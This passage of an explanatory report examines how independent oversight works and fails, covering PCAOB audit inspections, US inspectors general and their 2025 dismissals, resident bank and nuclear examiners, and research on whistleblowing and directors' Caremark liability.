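The board inspects a firm every year if it audits more than 100 listed companies, and otherwise at least once every three years. Inspectors pick some of the firm's audits, read the files and report publicly on what they find. In return, Congress let firms see a draft of the report and object to it, first to the board and then to the SEC. Congress also required any criticism of a firm's quality control, meaning how it supervises and checks its own audits, to stay secret if the firm fixes the problem within 12 months.

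### The client still pays

The Act moved the choice of auditor from managers to directors, but the company still chooses its auditor and pays the fee. Directors may also want an audit that raises few problems, since a large correction to the accounts embarrasses them too. They also rely on managers when judging the auditor. The PCAOB's staff interviewed more than 250 audit committee chairs in 2025, and Mondaq's *PCAOB Releases Summary Of Audit Committee Chair Conversations* reports that informal talks with management still play a "meaningful role" in how the chairs judge the auditor. The chairs also valued detailed information from management about the services they had to approve.

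An audit firm therefore still has a reason to stay on good terms with the people whose figures it checks. Experiments in which somebody else chose and paid the auditor suggest this incentive matters a good deal. Audit failures also continued after the reforms. EY, another of the four large firms, approved the accounts of the German payments company Wirecard for years before Wirecard collapsed in 2020.

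### Whether audits improved

The law's effect is hard to measure, because it reached almost every listed company at about the same time, just after scandals that would have made auditors more careful anyway. Researchers have mostly looked for firms that it affected differently. DeFond and Lennox (2011), in *The effect of SOX on small auditor exits and audit quality*, found that more than 600 small audit firms left the market after the law passed. These firms were generally worse auditors than those that stayed, and their clients' new auditors were more likely than the old ones to warn that a company might fail.

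Some foreign governments refused to let the PCAOB inspect auditors on their territory. In *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?*, Lamoreaux (2016) used this to compare foreign companies listed in the United States. Companies whose auditors the board could inspect got more warnings about possible failure and more reports of weak controls than companies whose auditors it could not. In *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility*, Gipper, Leuz and Maffett (2020) used the staggered start of the inspections and found that investors reacted more strongly to companies' earnings news afterwards, presumably because they trusted it more.

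The inspection reports themselves seem to have been less useful. Lennox and Pittman (2010), in *Auditing the Auditors*, found that audit firms did not gain or lose clients in line with their reports, and that the public knew less about firms' quality than under the old system of peer review. Inspections probably work mostly because auditors expect to be checked.

The most quoted figure from the reports is the share of inspected audits with a "Part I.A" deficiency, which means that the firm signed its opinion without enough evidence to support it. Such a deficiency does not necessarily mean that the accounts were wrong, as the PCAOB (2026) points out in its report on Deloitte. Inspectors also choose most of the audits they inspect because they look risky, so the rate is a poor guide to a firm's ordinary work.

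The rate for the Big Four (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) was 12 percent in 2020, 16 percent in 2021, 26 percent in both 2022 and 2023, and 20 percent in 2024, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year*. Across all the firms it inspected, the board found such deficiencies in 46 percent of audits in 2023 and 39 percent in 2024. Even with the caveats, these rates are high for a profession whose job is to provide assurance.

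### The PCAOB in 2025 and 2026

In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished the board. The Senate took the provision out, but the SEC, under new leadership, then reshaped the board. The board's chair, Erica Williams, resigned on July 22, 2025. Finance News Network's *SEC Appoints New Leadership to Audit Watchdog* describes her departure as a removal by the SEC. Combined SEC and board penalties against auditors fell 66 percent that year, to $17.9 million, and the board imposed 98 percent of its share before she left, according to BriefGlance's *Auditor Enforcement Drops 33% in 2025*.

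The SEC (2026) approved a 2026 budget of $362.1 million for the PCAOB, a cut of 9.4 percent that reduces the chair's pay by 52 percent and the other members' by 42 percent. The board expected its staff to fall from 864 to 817 over the year, Thomson Reuters reported in *PCAOB slashes 2026 budget*.

According to the law firm King & Spalding, departing member Christina Ho thought the cut was too small because the budget had grown by about 40 percent between 2022 and 2025, while her colleague Kara Stein worried about losing skilled staff. In the PCAOB's *Statement on the Adoption of the 2026 Budget*, one member argued for deeper cuts, saying that if rising deficiency rates had justified more inspectors, falling rates should justify fewer. But the rates depend on how hard inspectors look as well as on audit quality, so a regulator that finds fewer problems could keep losing the staff it needs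 to find them.

In January 2026 the SEC appointed Demetrios Logothetis as chair of the PCAOB, along with three new members, and kept only one member of the old board. Logothetis had spent 40 years at EY. He retired in 2019, which satisfies the Act's rule that an accountant who chairs the board must have been out of practice for five years. New administrations normally change the members, according to JD Supra's *SEC Installs New Chair and Board Members at Auditor Watchdog, PCAOB*.

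The board's legal powers haven't changed, but it plans to use them differently. In June it proposed dropping the requirement that the largest firms have an outside expert evaluate their quality control (Corso 2026, *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*). It has also asked for public comment on focusing inspections more on quality control (Mondaq 2026, *PCAOB Requests Public Comment On Strategic Priorities In First Open Meeting*). Because the Act keeps much of the board's criticism of quality control secret, that shift could leave the public with less to read.

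In August the board announced that it would close its Office of the Investor Advocate, as Cohn (2026) reported in *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*. It still takes some action against firms. In November it revoked the registration of 97, the largest mass revocation in its history, according to O'Bannon (2026) in *PCAOB Strips 97 Audit Firms of Registration*.

### The 2025 inspection results

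On August 13, 2026 the board published its findings on the six largest firms for the 2025 inspections. The Big Four's combined rate had dropped from 20 percent to 8 percent. Ho and Flook (2026), in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*, give the figures for each firm:

| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
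| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

EY credits a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. George Kramer, a lawyer for the board for 12 years, is sceptical in the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026). He calculates that the rate would have been between 14 and 17 percent if the Big Four had kept improving at their earlier pace, and he puts the odds that chance explains the fall at 1 in 14,000. This doesn't show whether the fall came from better audits, gentler inspectors or a different choice of audits to inspect.

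Kramer suspects that the firms got the board to strike out some of the inspectors' findings. The Deloitte and KPMG reports are dated May 21, PwC's June 12 and EY's July 22, and he thinks disputes over the drafts may explain the gap. The chair, his chief of staff and the SEC's chief accountant, who can rule on appeals, all used to work at EY, which had the steepest fall. Kramer asks whether they stepped aside from decisions about their old firm. He admits he is speculating, because the Act makes the whole process confidential.

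Some evidence points the other way. The acting chair, George Botic, told an investor group in September 2025, months before the new members arrived, that early results showed fewer flaws (Bloomberg Tax, *Major Audit Flaws Drop in Early Inspections From US Regulator*, 2025). Deloitte also had a rate of 4 percent in 2020, so single-digit rates have happened before. Audits by the large firms probably did improve, though perhaps by less than the published rates suggest. The audit committees that hire these firms can find this out more easily than investors can, because the Act does not stop an auditor from telling a client's committee which findings were in the draft.

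## The case for public inspectors with legal powers

The directors of the brake maker choose its audit firm, set the fee and decide each year whether to keep the firm. They have no such control over a public inspector with legal powers. The plant manager cannot refuse her entry, and the board cannot choose a more lenient inspector or decline to renew her contract, because she has no contract with the company.

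Supporters of public inspection also point out that auditors mostly work for investors. Shareholders may profit from a cheap, slightly unsafe bicycle brake, at least until somebody sues, and cyclists have no say in the audit. A legislature can give an inspector the job of protecting cyclists and the power to demand records that a hired auditor could only request. Evidence from auditing gives this view some support. Lamoreaux found that foreign auditors gave more warnings about failing clients when American inspectors could examine their work.

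A public inspector still depends on officials for her post and her budget, and sometimes those officials are the people she examines. The American inspectors general are a good test of how far a statute can protect someone in that position, because Congress spent decades adding protections and a president then ignored some of them.

### The Inspector General Act

In the 1970s congressional investigators found widespread mismanagement at the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare, where the audit and investigation units were weak. Congress gave the department an inspector general in 1976, and the Inspector General Act of 1978 established inspectors general at 12 agencies. The Senate committee behind the Act considered it a conflict of interest for auditors to work under the person who runs the programmes they audit, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Inspectors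 General in the Federal Government* (2026). The Service, which advises Congress, counts 70 inspectors general today, 63 of them under the Act.

The president nominates the inspectors general at 33 of the larger agencies, and the Senate confirms them. Federal law (5 U.S.C. § 403) requires that they be chosen "without regard to political affiliation", on the basis of integrity and skill in a field such as accounting, law or investigations. At 30 smaller bodies, the agency's head appoints the inspector general. A lawyer for the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, argued that an overseer is more independent the further the appointing official is from the audited body. By that standard, inspectors general at the smaller agencies are less independent.

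Congress fixed the pay of inspectors general at the larger agencies and barred cash bonuses. An inspector general takes legal advice from her own counsel or another inspector general's, so the agency's lawyers do not decide what she may do. Within the agency, she reports only to the head or the deputy. Neither may stop her from starting, carrying out or finishing an audit or investigation, or from issuing a subpoena, although some agency heads can intervene on national security grounds. If the brake maker's auditor had the same protections, the finance director who booked next quarter's sales early could not cut her bonus or call off her audit.

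The Act gives an inspector general direct access to her agency's records and lets her subpoena documents from outsiders such as contractors. Most inspectors general cannot force a witness to testify, which matters when the witness has left the government. In 2015 lawyers at the Justice Department concluded that its inspector general was not entitled to see certain wiretap, grand jury and credit records, and Congress strengthened the right of access the following year. Since 2022 an inspector general who has reported a refusal must also tell the relevant committees of Congress if the agency has not complied after 30 days, according to the notes to the statute on CustomsMobile.

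A U.S. federal inspector general answers to Congress as well as to the head of her agency. Twice a year she gives the head a report on her work, including recommendations that the agency has not carried out. The head must pass it to Congress within 30 days and may add comments but not change it. She must also post her audits and inspection reports online within three days of submitting the final version. The U.S. Code also requires her to report suspected federal crimes to the attorney general.

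The Act provides a "seven-day letter" for urgent matters. An inspector general who finds "particularly serious or flagrant problems" reports them immediately to the head of the agency, who must send the report to Congress, unaltered, within seven calendar days. Under the same rule, the engineer who found the brake maker's faulty test rig could write to the head of the company, who would have a week to forward her memo, unaltered, to the shareholders.

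The 2008 amendments protected the inspector general's budget by requiring the president's budget to show Congress her own estimate beside the amount he proposes. The president's budget must also include any comment from her that the proposed amount would "substantially inhibit" her work. The same law created a council of inspectors general, which sets standards, suggests candidates for vacancies and investigates complaints against its members.

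An inspector general still cannot order the agency to do anything. She makes recommendations, and the law ensures that people with more power hear about them. Her job is protected in much the same way.

### Thirty days' notice

The president may remove an inspector general at a larger agency for any reason but must tell Congress what it is. On his first day in office in 1981, Ronald Reagan removed all 15 then serving, according to the Congressional Research Service (2024). Later presidents mostly avoided removing them at the start of a new administration, though no law prevented it. In 2008 Congress required the president to send it his reasons at least 30 days before removing one.

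Donald Trump followed that rule in 2020. Each time he removed a permanent inspector general, he notified Congress first and wrote that he "no longer" had "confidence" in the official. The Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Removal of IGs Under the Inspector General Act* reports that a bipartisan group of senators found this explanation insufficient. The House passed a bill that would have allowed removal only for reasons such as inefficiency or abuse of authority, according to the Service's *Congress's Authority to Limit the Removal of Inspectors General*, but it did not become law.

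Congress settled for a stricter notice requirement in 2022. The president must now give a "substantive rationale, including detailed and case-specific reasons" (quoted in Congressional Research Service, 2025) and disclose any inquiry into the inspector general's conduct. The amendments also restrict his power to send an inspector general home during the notice period, and they limit temporary replacements to people who already work in an inspector general's office.

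### The dismissals of January 2025

On January 24, 2025, four days into his second term, Trump dismissed more than a dozen inspectors general without notifying Congress. The two-sentence email cited "changing priorities". The inspectors' agencies then cut off their access to computers and buildings, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's entry on *Storch v. Hegseth*. Trump told reporters that he did not know them but "some people thought that some were unfair". The Congressional Research Service counts 18 removals early in the term, while the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities (2025), a research group, says the 17th removal came that October.

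Eight of the dismissed officials, including Robert Storch of the Defense Department, sued in February. Judge Ana Reyes refused their emergency request within two days. In September she called it "obvious" that the president had broken the law, Law & Crime reported, but she declined to reinstate them.

A court normally orders reinstatement only if the plaintiffs would otherwise suffer "irreparable" harm, which money cannot make good. She reasoned that Trump could have removed all eight lawfully by writing to Congress and waiting 30 days, so his breach deprived them of a month in office. If she reinstated them, he could send the notice and dismiss them again 30 days later. The Senate had also confirmed some of their successors by then, according to FedManager's *Federal Judge Rules President Trump Violated Law in Firing Inspectors General*. Mark Greenblatt, the dismissed inspector general of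 the Interior Department, who had not joined the suit, told Government Executive (2025) that recognizing the violation still "matters" in a nation of laws.

The judge put off deciding the claim for back pay until the Supreme Court ruled in another case, *Trump v. Slaughter*. In July 2026, after that ruling, she told both sides to prepare for motions on a final judgment, with a conference planned for late August.

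### What the Supreme Court changed

Rebecca Slaughter was a member of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer law. By statute the president could remove a commissioner only for cause, but Trump removed her without cause. On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 for him and overturned a 1935 precedent that protected such officials. The majority reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, so he must be able to remove at will the people who exercise it for him. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that similar protections at dozens of other commissions are now precarious.

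The Inspector General Act never required cause for removal, so the decision does not directly weaken it. But the decision makes the remedy the House proposed in 2020 much riskier, because a court might strike it down. It also strengthens the argument that even a 30-day wait burdens the president's power too much, a question Reyes did not decide.

The ruling may not apply to inspectors general, because the Court did not settle how far Congress can protect "inferior officers", who work under a more senior official. Inspectors general fit that description fairly well, since they work under the general supervision of their agency's head and issue no regulations. But the president appoints many of them, with the Senate's consent, and they exercise legal powers such as the subpoena.

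Lower courts have so far read the decision narrowly. In the first ruling on the question, a district judge upheld protections for inferior officers (Baker, Bednar and Wildermuth 2026, *Inferior Officers Protections Post-Slaughter*). In October a New York judge upheld them for Maurene Comey, a federal prosecutor whom the Justice Department had dismissed by email. The law let the department remove her only for a cause connected with "the efficiency of the service", and only after notice and a chance to reply (Furman 2026, *Comey v. United States Department of Justice*). The judge reinstated her retroactively and ordered back pay up to the day she took another job (CBS News, *Maurene Comey, James Comey's daughter, was unlawfully fired, judge rules*).

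Comey, a prosecutor, got a better remedy than eight inspectors general because her statute gave her rights she could enforce, including the right to answer the charge. The inspectors general who lost their posts in January 2025 had no such right, because the law required notice to Congress, not to them. On the day it decided *Slaughter*, the Supreme Court also ruled for Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor, partly because the administration had not let her argue her case (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed*).

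### What notice is worth

A rule requiring 30 days' notice before an inspector general is dismissed gives her time to finish a report or hand her evidence to someone who will use it. It also lets senators ask questions while she is still in office. Trump did not give the inspectors general he dismissed in January 2025 those 30 days.

The penalty for breaking the rule is small. An inspector general earns roughly $200,000 a year, so 30 days' pay is about $16,000. If a court awarded that sum to each of the eight, taxpayers would pay about $130,000 in total. This would do little to deter a president who wants to remove someone immediately. The amount could be larger if the court decided that the dismissals had no legal effect, since the inspectors general would then be owed pay for longer.

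Congress therefore has to enforce the law, and it did little. CBS News reported that senators asked the White House for the missing notice and reasons but had received no reply by September 2025. Meanwhile, the Senate had confirmed a new inspector general for the Department of Veterans Affairs. The statute did not save the officials' posts in 2020 either, although Trump followed the rules then. The custom against mass dismissals probably protected inspectors general for longer than the statute did.

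Governments can also weaken inspectors without removing them. In late 2025 the White House budget office withheld money from the council of inspectors general, which shut down for more than a month. Its public library of reports went offline, along with several offices' web pages for reporting fraud. Many posts have stayed vacant, and some offices now have political appointees in management. One early analysis found that the number of reports from some offices fell sharply in the first half of the 2026 financial year, though staff cuts may explain part of the drop. *From Watchdogs to ‘Lapdogs’* (Katz, 2026) also describes cancelled reports and deleted web pages.

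Bill Pulte, who heads the Federal Housing Finance Agency, moved in October 2026 to cut his inspector general's budget by more than 60 percent. The inspector general's office had earlier sent prosecutors a report on whether officials had improperly obtained the mortgage records of prominent Democrats, and its acting head then lost his post. Talking Points Memo's *Bill Pulte Guts the IG Office That Investigated Him* treats the cut as retaliation. The office's staff told Congress that it would have to cut 70 to 80 percent of its workforce and end almost all criminal investigations. The agency is funded by fees from the companies it regulates, not by annual appropriations from Congress, which probably makes the cut easier.

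Congress has given a few inspectors general different protections. The Postal Service's inspector general serves a seven-year term and can be removed only for cause, by a vote of at least seven of the nine postal governors and three members of a separate commission. Removing the Capitol Police's inspector general takes a unanimous vote of its board. Requiring several people to agree makes an inspector harder to remove than one who can be dismissed by email, but critics argue that such rules would also keep a poor inspector in place.

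### Inspectors with a desk on site

Bank and nuclear inspectors do not work for the bank or plant they inspect, so its managers cannot dismiss them. But conditions inside can change faster than an annual visit would show. A bank, for example, can double a risky position in an afternoon. Regulators therefore station examiners permanently at some large banks, where they read internal risk reports, question managers and test particular lines of business. Anthropic, an AI developer, compared the outside evaluators it admitted in 2026 to these examiners.

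The Nuclear Regulatory Commission began placing resident inspectors at power plants in the late 1970s and expanded the programme after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. It has usually kept at least two at each site. They walk through the plant without an escort, watch the control room and check repairs, and they can arrive quickly when something breaks at night. They report to the commission's regional office, and the commission has generally reassigned them within seven years to limit regulatory capture.

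Examiners can be captured, meaning they come to favor the firms they oversee, without being bribed. An examiner who eats in a bank's canteen and depends on its staff to explain its systems may, after a few years, come to see the bank's views as common sense. She may also hope to work there one day.

In 2009 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to find out why its supervisors had done so little before the financial crisis. Beim and Christopher McCurdy, a member of the bank's staff, interviewed supervisors for their *Report on Systemic Risk and Bank Supervision*. Several described excessive deference to the banks, and one said that capture had set in within three weeks of starting the job. Supervisors had often assumed that large banks could control their own risks. Beim and McCurdy also blamed the New York Fed's culture, in which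 staff feared contradicting their superiors and seeking consensus weakened their conclusions. Their evidence consists of recollections after the crisis, with no comparison group, so it cannot show how much harm the deference did, but the supervisors had little reason to invent such an unflattering account.

Three years later the New York Fed dismissed Carmen Segarra, an examiner at Goldman Sachs, after about seven months. She alleged that her superiors had pressed her to change a finding that the bank lacked an adequate policy on conflicts of interest. The New York Fed denied dismissing her over the finding, and a judge threw out her suit, ruling that the law she relied on did not cover her complaint. If her account is right, an examiner can lose her job over a finding even when the bank she examines has no power to fire her.

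Resident examiners can also see a problem and not pursue it. In 2017, the OCC reviewed its own supervision of Wells Fargo and found that its examiners had known in 2010 of about 700 whistleblower complaints connected with sales incentives. The examiners raised the matter with a senior executive, but the reviewers found no sign that they had made the bank investigate the cause.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has faced similar criticism. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking boric acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the coolant. The commission's resident inspectors had not spotted the damage. Its headquarters staff had suspected cracks in the lid and drafted an order to shut the plant for inspection by the end of 2001, but then let it run until February. The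 commission's inspector general concluded that the staff had allowed the delay largely to spare the owner money. The chairman rejected that conclusion, but outsiders could at least read both sides, because an official with legal protection had investigated the regulator.

### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank, in California, failed on March 10, 2023. It had put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. Depositors withdrew $42 billion in one day, and the bank expected requests for another $100 billion the next morning.

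Seven weeks later, the Federal Reserve published a review of its own supervision, led by Michael Barr, its vice chair for supervision. The review found that the bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks. Examiners had identified problems in how it managed interest-rate risk in 2020, 2021 and 2022, but had not issued a formal finding about them. In late 2021 they criticized its plans for a shortage of cash but still rated it satisfactory in that area. In 2022 they rated its governance deficient and began to prepare an enforcement agreement, but had not delivered it when the bank collapsed.

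In DeAngelo's terms, the supervisors were fairly good at discovering problems and poor at acting on them. They could read almost anything, the bank could not dismiss them, and the Federal Reserve had legal power to demand changes. Yet staff told the reviewers that they had felt pressure to lighten the burden on banks and to collect more evidence before acting, although no written policy required it. Between 2016 and 2022, the banking industry's assets grew by 37 percent while the Federal Reserve's supervisory staff shrank by 3 percent. Even without capture, a cautious agency with too few people might have moved just as slowly.

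The Fed was reviewing itself, but Barr had taken office only in July 2022, so he had less reason than his predecessors to defend earlier policy. The Federal Reserve's inspector general published a separate review in September 2023 that also found serious faults in the supervision.

### Whether closeness helps

Studying only disasters gives a biased picture of supervision, because no one writes a review when an examiner steers a bank away from trouble. Several economists have instead looked for cases where the amount or kind of supervision changed for reasons unrelated to a bank's health.

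*The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2020) used records of how Federal Reserve supervisors spend their time. Supervisors give extra attention to the largest few banks in each of the Fed's 12 districts, so two banks of the same size may get different amounts of attention if one has bigger neighbours. The paper matched and compared such banks. The closely supervised ones held less risky loans and had steadier earnings, and they grew about as fast and were about as profitable as the others.

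John Kandrac and Bernd Schlusche studied a loss of bank supervisors caused by an office move. In 1983 the regulator of savings and loan associations in several southern states moved its office from Little Rock to Dallas, and only 11 of its 48 supervisory staff went with it. The regulator then carried out fewer examinations. The associations it supervised grew faster and put more into risky property than those in other districts, and more of them failed. Gopalan, Kalda and Manela found a similar effect when the OCC closed local field offices. The banks those offices had supervised paid out more cash to shareholders, borrowed more and ran a higher risk of failure than comparable banks nearby.

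These results suggest that nearby and frequent supervision usually helps, but closeness can also make supervisors more lenient. *Inconsistent Regulators* (2014), by Agarwal, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, compared state and federal supervisors, who by rule take turns examining the same state-chartered banks on a fixed schedule. Federal examiners lowered a bank's rating almost twice as often as state examiners did. States with more lenient supervisors had more bank failures. The paper attributed the difference between state and federal supervisors mainly to the weight that state supervisors gave to the local economy and partly to their smaller resources. It found no evidence that state supervisors went easy on banks in the hope of a job.

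A supervisor can therefore work close to a bank without sharing its interests. None of these studies compares resident examiners with visiting ones, so the evidence for keeping examiners permanently on site is indirect. Personal familiarity may also affect what inspectors report. In *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016) found that, across nearly 17,000 audits of factory working conditions, auditors reported fewer violations at factories they had visited before. The factories may have improved between visits, though the researchers tried to account for this. Rotating inspectors every few years is a reasonable precaution, but each new inspector has to learn where records such as failed brake tests are kept.

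## The case for relying on insiders who speak up and on liability

Sceptics of formal oversight think auditors and inspectors cost a great deal, see mostly what managers show them and reassure the public more than they should. They would rather rely on insiders, such as a technician at a brake factory who records the failed tests himself and already knows where the company keeps them. They want to make it safe, and perhaps profitable, for him to speak, and to make the company and its directors pay for the harm if nobody listens.

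### Power's criticism of auditing

Michael Power, an accounting professor at the London School of Economics and a former auditor, made the sceptics' best-known argument in *The Audit Society* (1997). He described an "audit explosion" in Britain, where governments had extended auditing from company accounts to hospitals, schools and universities.

An auditor cannot check everything an organization does, so she looks at its control systems and the records they produce. Organizations that expect an audit therefore learn to produce records that an auditor can check, and people start to direct their work toward producing those records. The auditor finds the records in order and signs, and others are reassured by her signature. In Power's words, an organization's effectiveness is "not so much verified as constructed around the audit process itself".

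Suppose an inspector visits the brake factory. She can't retest 100,000 brakes, so she asks for the written procedure and the signed test forms. The manager responds by hiring a clerk to make sure every form is complete. The next inspection goes very well, even though the test rig is still out of calibration.

Power's examples include the British government's assessments of university research. According to *In checking, we trust* (1997), a Times Higher Education review of the book, the assessments encouraged academics to teach less and write more. Work that nobody had found a way to measure, such as editing books or reviewing colleagues' papers, lost its official value.

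Power's book explains how auditing can go wrong better than it shows how often it does. In *Twenty-five years of the audit society*, Power (2024) discusses the objection that he had "sampled on the dependent variable", meaning he picked cases where the problem had already appeared. The studies of bank supervision and audit inspection suggest that some kinds of checking improve more than the paperwork.

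### Who exposes fraud

In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2009; published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2010), Dyck, Morse and Zingales investigated who brings fraud to light. They started with lawsuits that shareholders filed between 1996 and 2004 against American companies with more than $750 million in assets. Removing weak cases, such as those that judges dismissed, left 216 alleged frauds. They read hundreds of news articles about each one to find out who had started its exposure. For Enron, they credit the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal*, not Sherron Watkins.

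Managers or directors revealed 64 of the frauds themselves. Of the other 152, employees revealed 17 percent, more than any other group. Short sellers, who profit when a share price falls, revealed about 14 percent. Journalists and industry regulators, such as the Food and Drug Administration, revealed 13 percent each. Auditors revealed about 10 percent and the SEC 7 percent, although finding such problems is much closer to their job. When the researchers gave more weight to frauds that led to larger fines and settlements, the journalists' share rose to 24 percent and the auditors' fell to 7 percent.

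These figures weaken the case for relying on auditors, but they leave out the frauds that auditors prevented or stopped early. After the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the auditors' share rose from 6 to 24 percent, while the employees' share fell from 18 to 13 percent. The sample ends in 2004, so the change may not have lasted.

Money seems to make employees more willing to report fraud. The False Claims Act gives people who expose fraud against the US government between 15 and 30 percent of what it recovers. In health care, where companies send many of their bills to the government, employees exposed 41 percent of the frauds, compared with 14 percent in other industries. In the three reward cases that had settled, the whistleblowers received $35 million, $35 million and $70 million. Dyck and colleagues also checked whether rewards attract bad claims, and found that a smaller share of shareholder suits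 was frivolous in health care than in other industries. With only about 27 employee cases, though, the exact percentages don't mean much.

Most corporate fraud probably never comes to light. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, estimated how much stays hidden by studying Arthur Andersen's former clients, which new auditors, journalists and short sellers examined unusually closely after Enron collapsed. Suppose fraud is normally caught at 1 company in 100, but was caught at 3 in 100 of these former clients. If the two groups were equally dishonest beforehand, normal scrutiny catches at most a third of the fraud, since even the closer examination may have missed some.

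"How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?" estimates that about a third of corporate fraud is detected, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 24 to 45 percent. It also estimates that about 10 percent of large listed American companies commit securities fraud in an average year. The method assumes that Arthur Andersen's clients were no more likely to commit fraud than other companies. Earlier research supports that assumption, but if Andersen's clients were worse, less fraud is hidden than the paper estimates.

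Some employees must know about many of these hidden frauds. Suppose ten people at the brake factory know that the company fakes its tests, and each has a 5 percent chance of telling an outsider. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one of them speaks is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent. If each person's chance rises to 10 percent, that figure rises to about 65 percent. In practice, people watch what happens to one another, so a manager who dismisses the first person to speak may silence the other nine.

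### Protection and rewards

American law tries to make insiders more likely to speak up. Section 806 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act forbids listed companies to retaliate against employees who report suspected fraud to a supervisor, a federal agency or Congress. An employee who faces retaliation can complain to the Labor Department, which can order the company to reinstate her with back pay.

The law professor Richard Moberly found that employees won only 3.6 percent of these cases at the initial stage and 6.5 percent of appeals during the first three years of decisions. Many lost on legal points, such as a missed deadline, before anyone decided whether the company had retaliated. Congress later doubled the time limit for filing to 180 days.

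The Supreme Court also made these cases easier to win in 2024. Trevor Murray, who wrote research for the bank UBS, said the bank dismissed him in 2012 after he complained of pressure to slant his reports. The Court ruled unanimously that he had to prove only that his complaint contributed to the dismissal, not that the bank intended to retaliate. But in 2025 an appeals court threw out his jury award because of a flaw in the judge's instructions.

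The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 added rewards. If a tip leads to penalties of more than $1 million, the SEC pays the whistleblower between 10 and 30 percent of the money it collects. By September 2024 it had paid more than $2.2 billion to 444 people. In the final 12 months of that period, it paid 47 people and received almost 25,000 tips, more than half of them from two individuals. Excluding those two individuals' tips, it still received over 200 for each person it paid. The ratio is rough, because awards usually come years after the tip, but few people who send a tip can expect any money.

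The Dodd-Frank Act also lets employees sue for double back pay, but the Supreme Court ruled in 2018 that this provision covers only people who have reported to the SEC. Someone who tells only her boss must rely on the weaker Sarbanes-Oxley remedy. That remedy covers reports of fraud and breaches of securities rules, so it would probably do little for an engineer at an AI developer who warned of a danger that no law forbids.

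Dyck and colleagues found no sign that the Sarbanes-Oxley protections had brought more employees forward by 2004. They suggest that keeping a job is a small benefit to someone whose colleagues shun her, and no benefit if the company goes bankrupt.

### Making directors liable

If the brake maker sells faulty brakes, injured cyclists can sue it, but the shareholders bear the cost. The directors lose little unless someone can hold them personally liable. Shareholders can try to do this in Delaware, where most large American companies are incorporated, by suing on the company's behalf. Any money the directors pay then goes to the company.

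The claim takes its name from Caremark, a health-care company that pleaded guilty to fraud over payments to doctors and paid about $250 million. William Allen, a Delaware judge, approved a settlement with its directors in 1996 and wrote that a board must try in good faith to set up a system that brings legal problems to its attention. He also called such a claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a shareholder to win on.

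The state's Supreme Court adopted the duty in 2006. Directors breach it if they make no effort to set up a reporting system, or if they have one and consciously ignore its warnings. Shareholders who sue must show bad faith, not just carelessness. Before they can question witnesses, they usually also have to convince a judge that the board could not fairly decide for itself whether to sue. Until 2019 judges dismissed nearly all such claims at that stage.

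*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) was a shareholder lawsuit against the directors of Blue Bell Creameries, a Texas company that made only ice cream. Three people died after listeria bacteria contaminated its products. Managers had received repeated warnings about contamination, but the board had no committee for food safety, no regular time to discuss it and no rule that managers must report on it. The directors argued that the company had followed government food regulations and that managers had briefed them on operations. The Delaware Supreme Court found this insufficient and let the case proceed, because food safety was "mission critical" for an ice cream maker. The case later settled for $60 million.

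A Delaware judge applied the same reasoning to Boeing in 2021, after two crashes of its 737 MAX aircraft killed 346 people. The shareholders had plausibly alleged that the board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety, did not regularly discuss safety, and treated the first crash as a public relations problem. Boeing's directors settled for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid.

These rulings help with a problem that DeAngelo's definition of audit quality leaves out, which is that directors would be safer not seeing warnings if they were liable only for the ones they had seen. After *Marchand*, a board that arranges not to hear about its company's main danger is taking a legal risk.

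But judges decide these early motions largely from board minutes and similar documents. A cautious board can therefore protect itself by creating a safety committee that meets every quarter and keeps good minutes, even if none of its members understand brakes. Power's criticism of auditing applies to this kind of liability too.

The doctrine also has limits, and judges still dismiss most claims brought under it. In 2009 a Delaware court dismissed a similar claim that Citigroup's directors had failed to watch the bank's exposure to risky mortgages, because the duty mainly concerns breaking the law and not bad business decisions. A 2023 ruling extended the duty to senior executives, but in 2025 Delaware's legislature narrowed the internal documents that shareholders can demand before they sue, which will probably make these cases harder to build.

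### Company hotlines

Companies would usually rather learn about a problem from an employee before a regulator does, and many pay an outside firm to run a hotline. *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020) uses one such firm's data on nearly two million reports at more than 1,000 listed American companies. Companies whose employees filed more reports later faced fewer major lawsuits and smaller government fines.

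*Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018), the two researchers' summary of an earlier draft, gives the size of the effect. A company whose hotline use was one standard deviation above average had 6.9 percent fewer pending lawsuits over the next three years and paid 20.4 percent less to settle them. Companies that seemed to manipulate their earnings more used their hotlines less.

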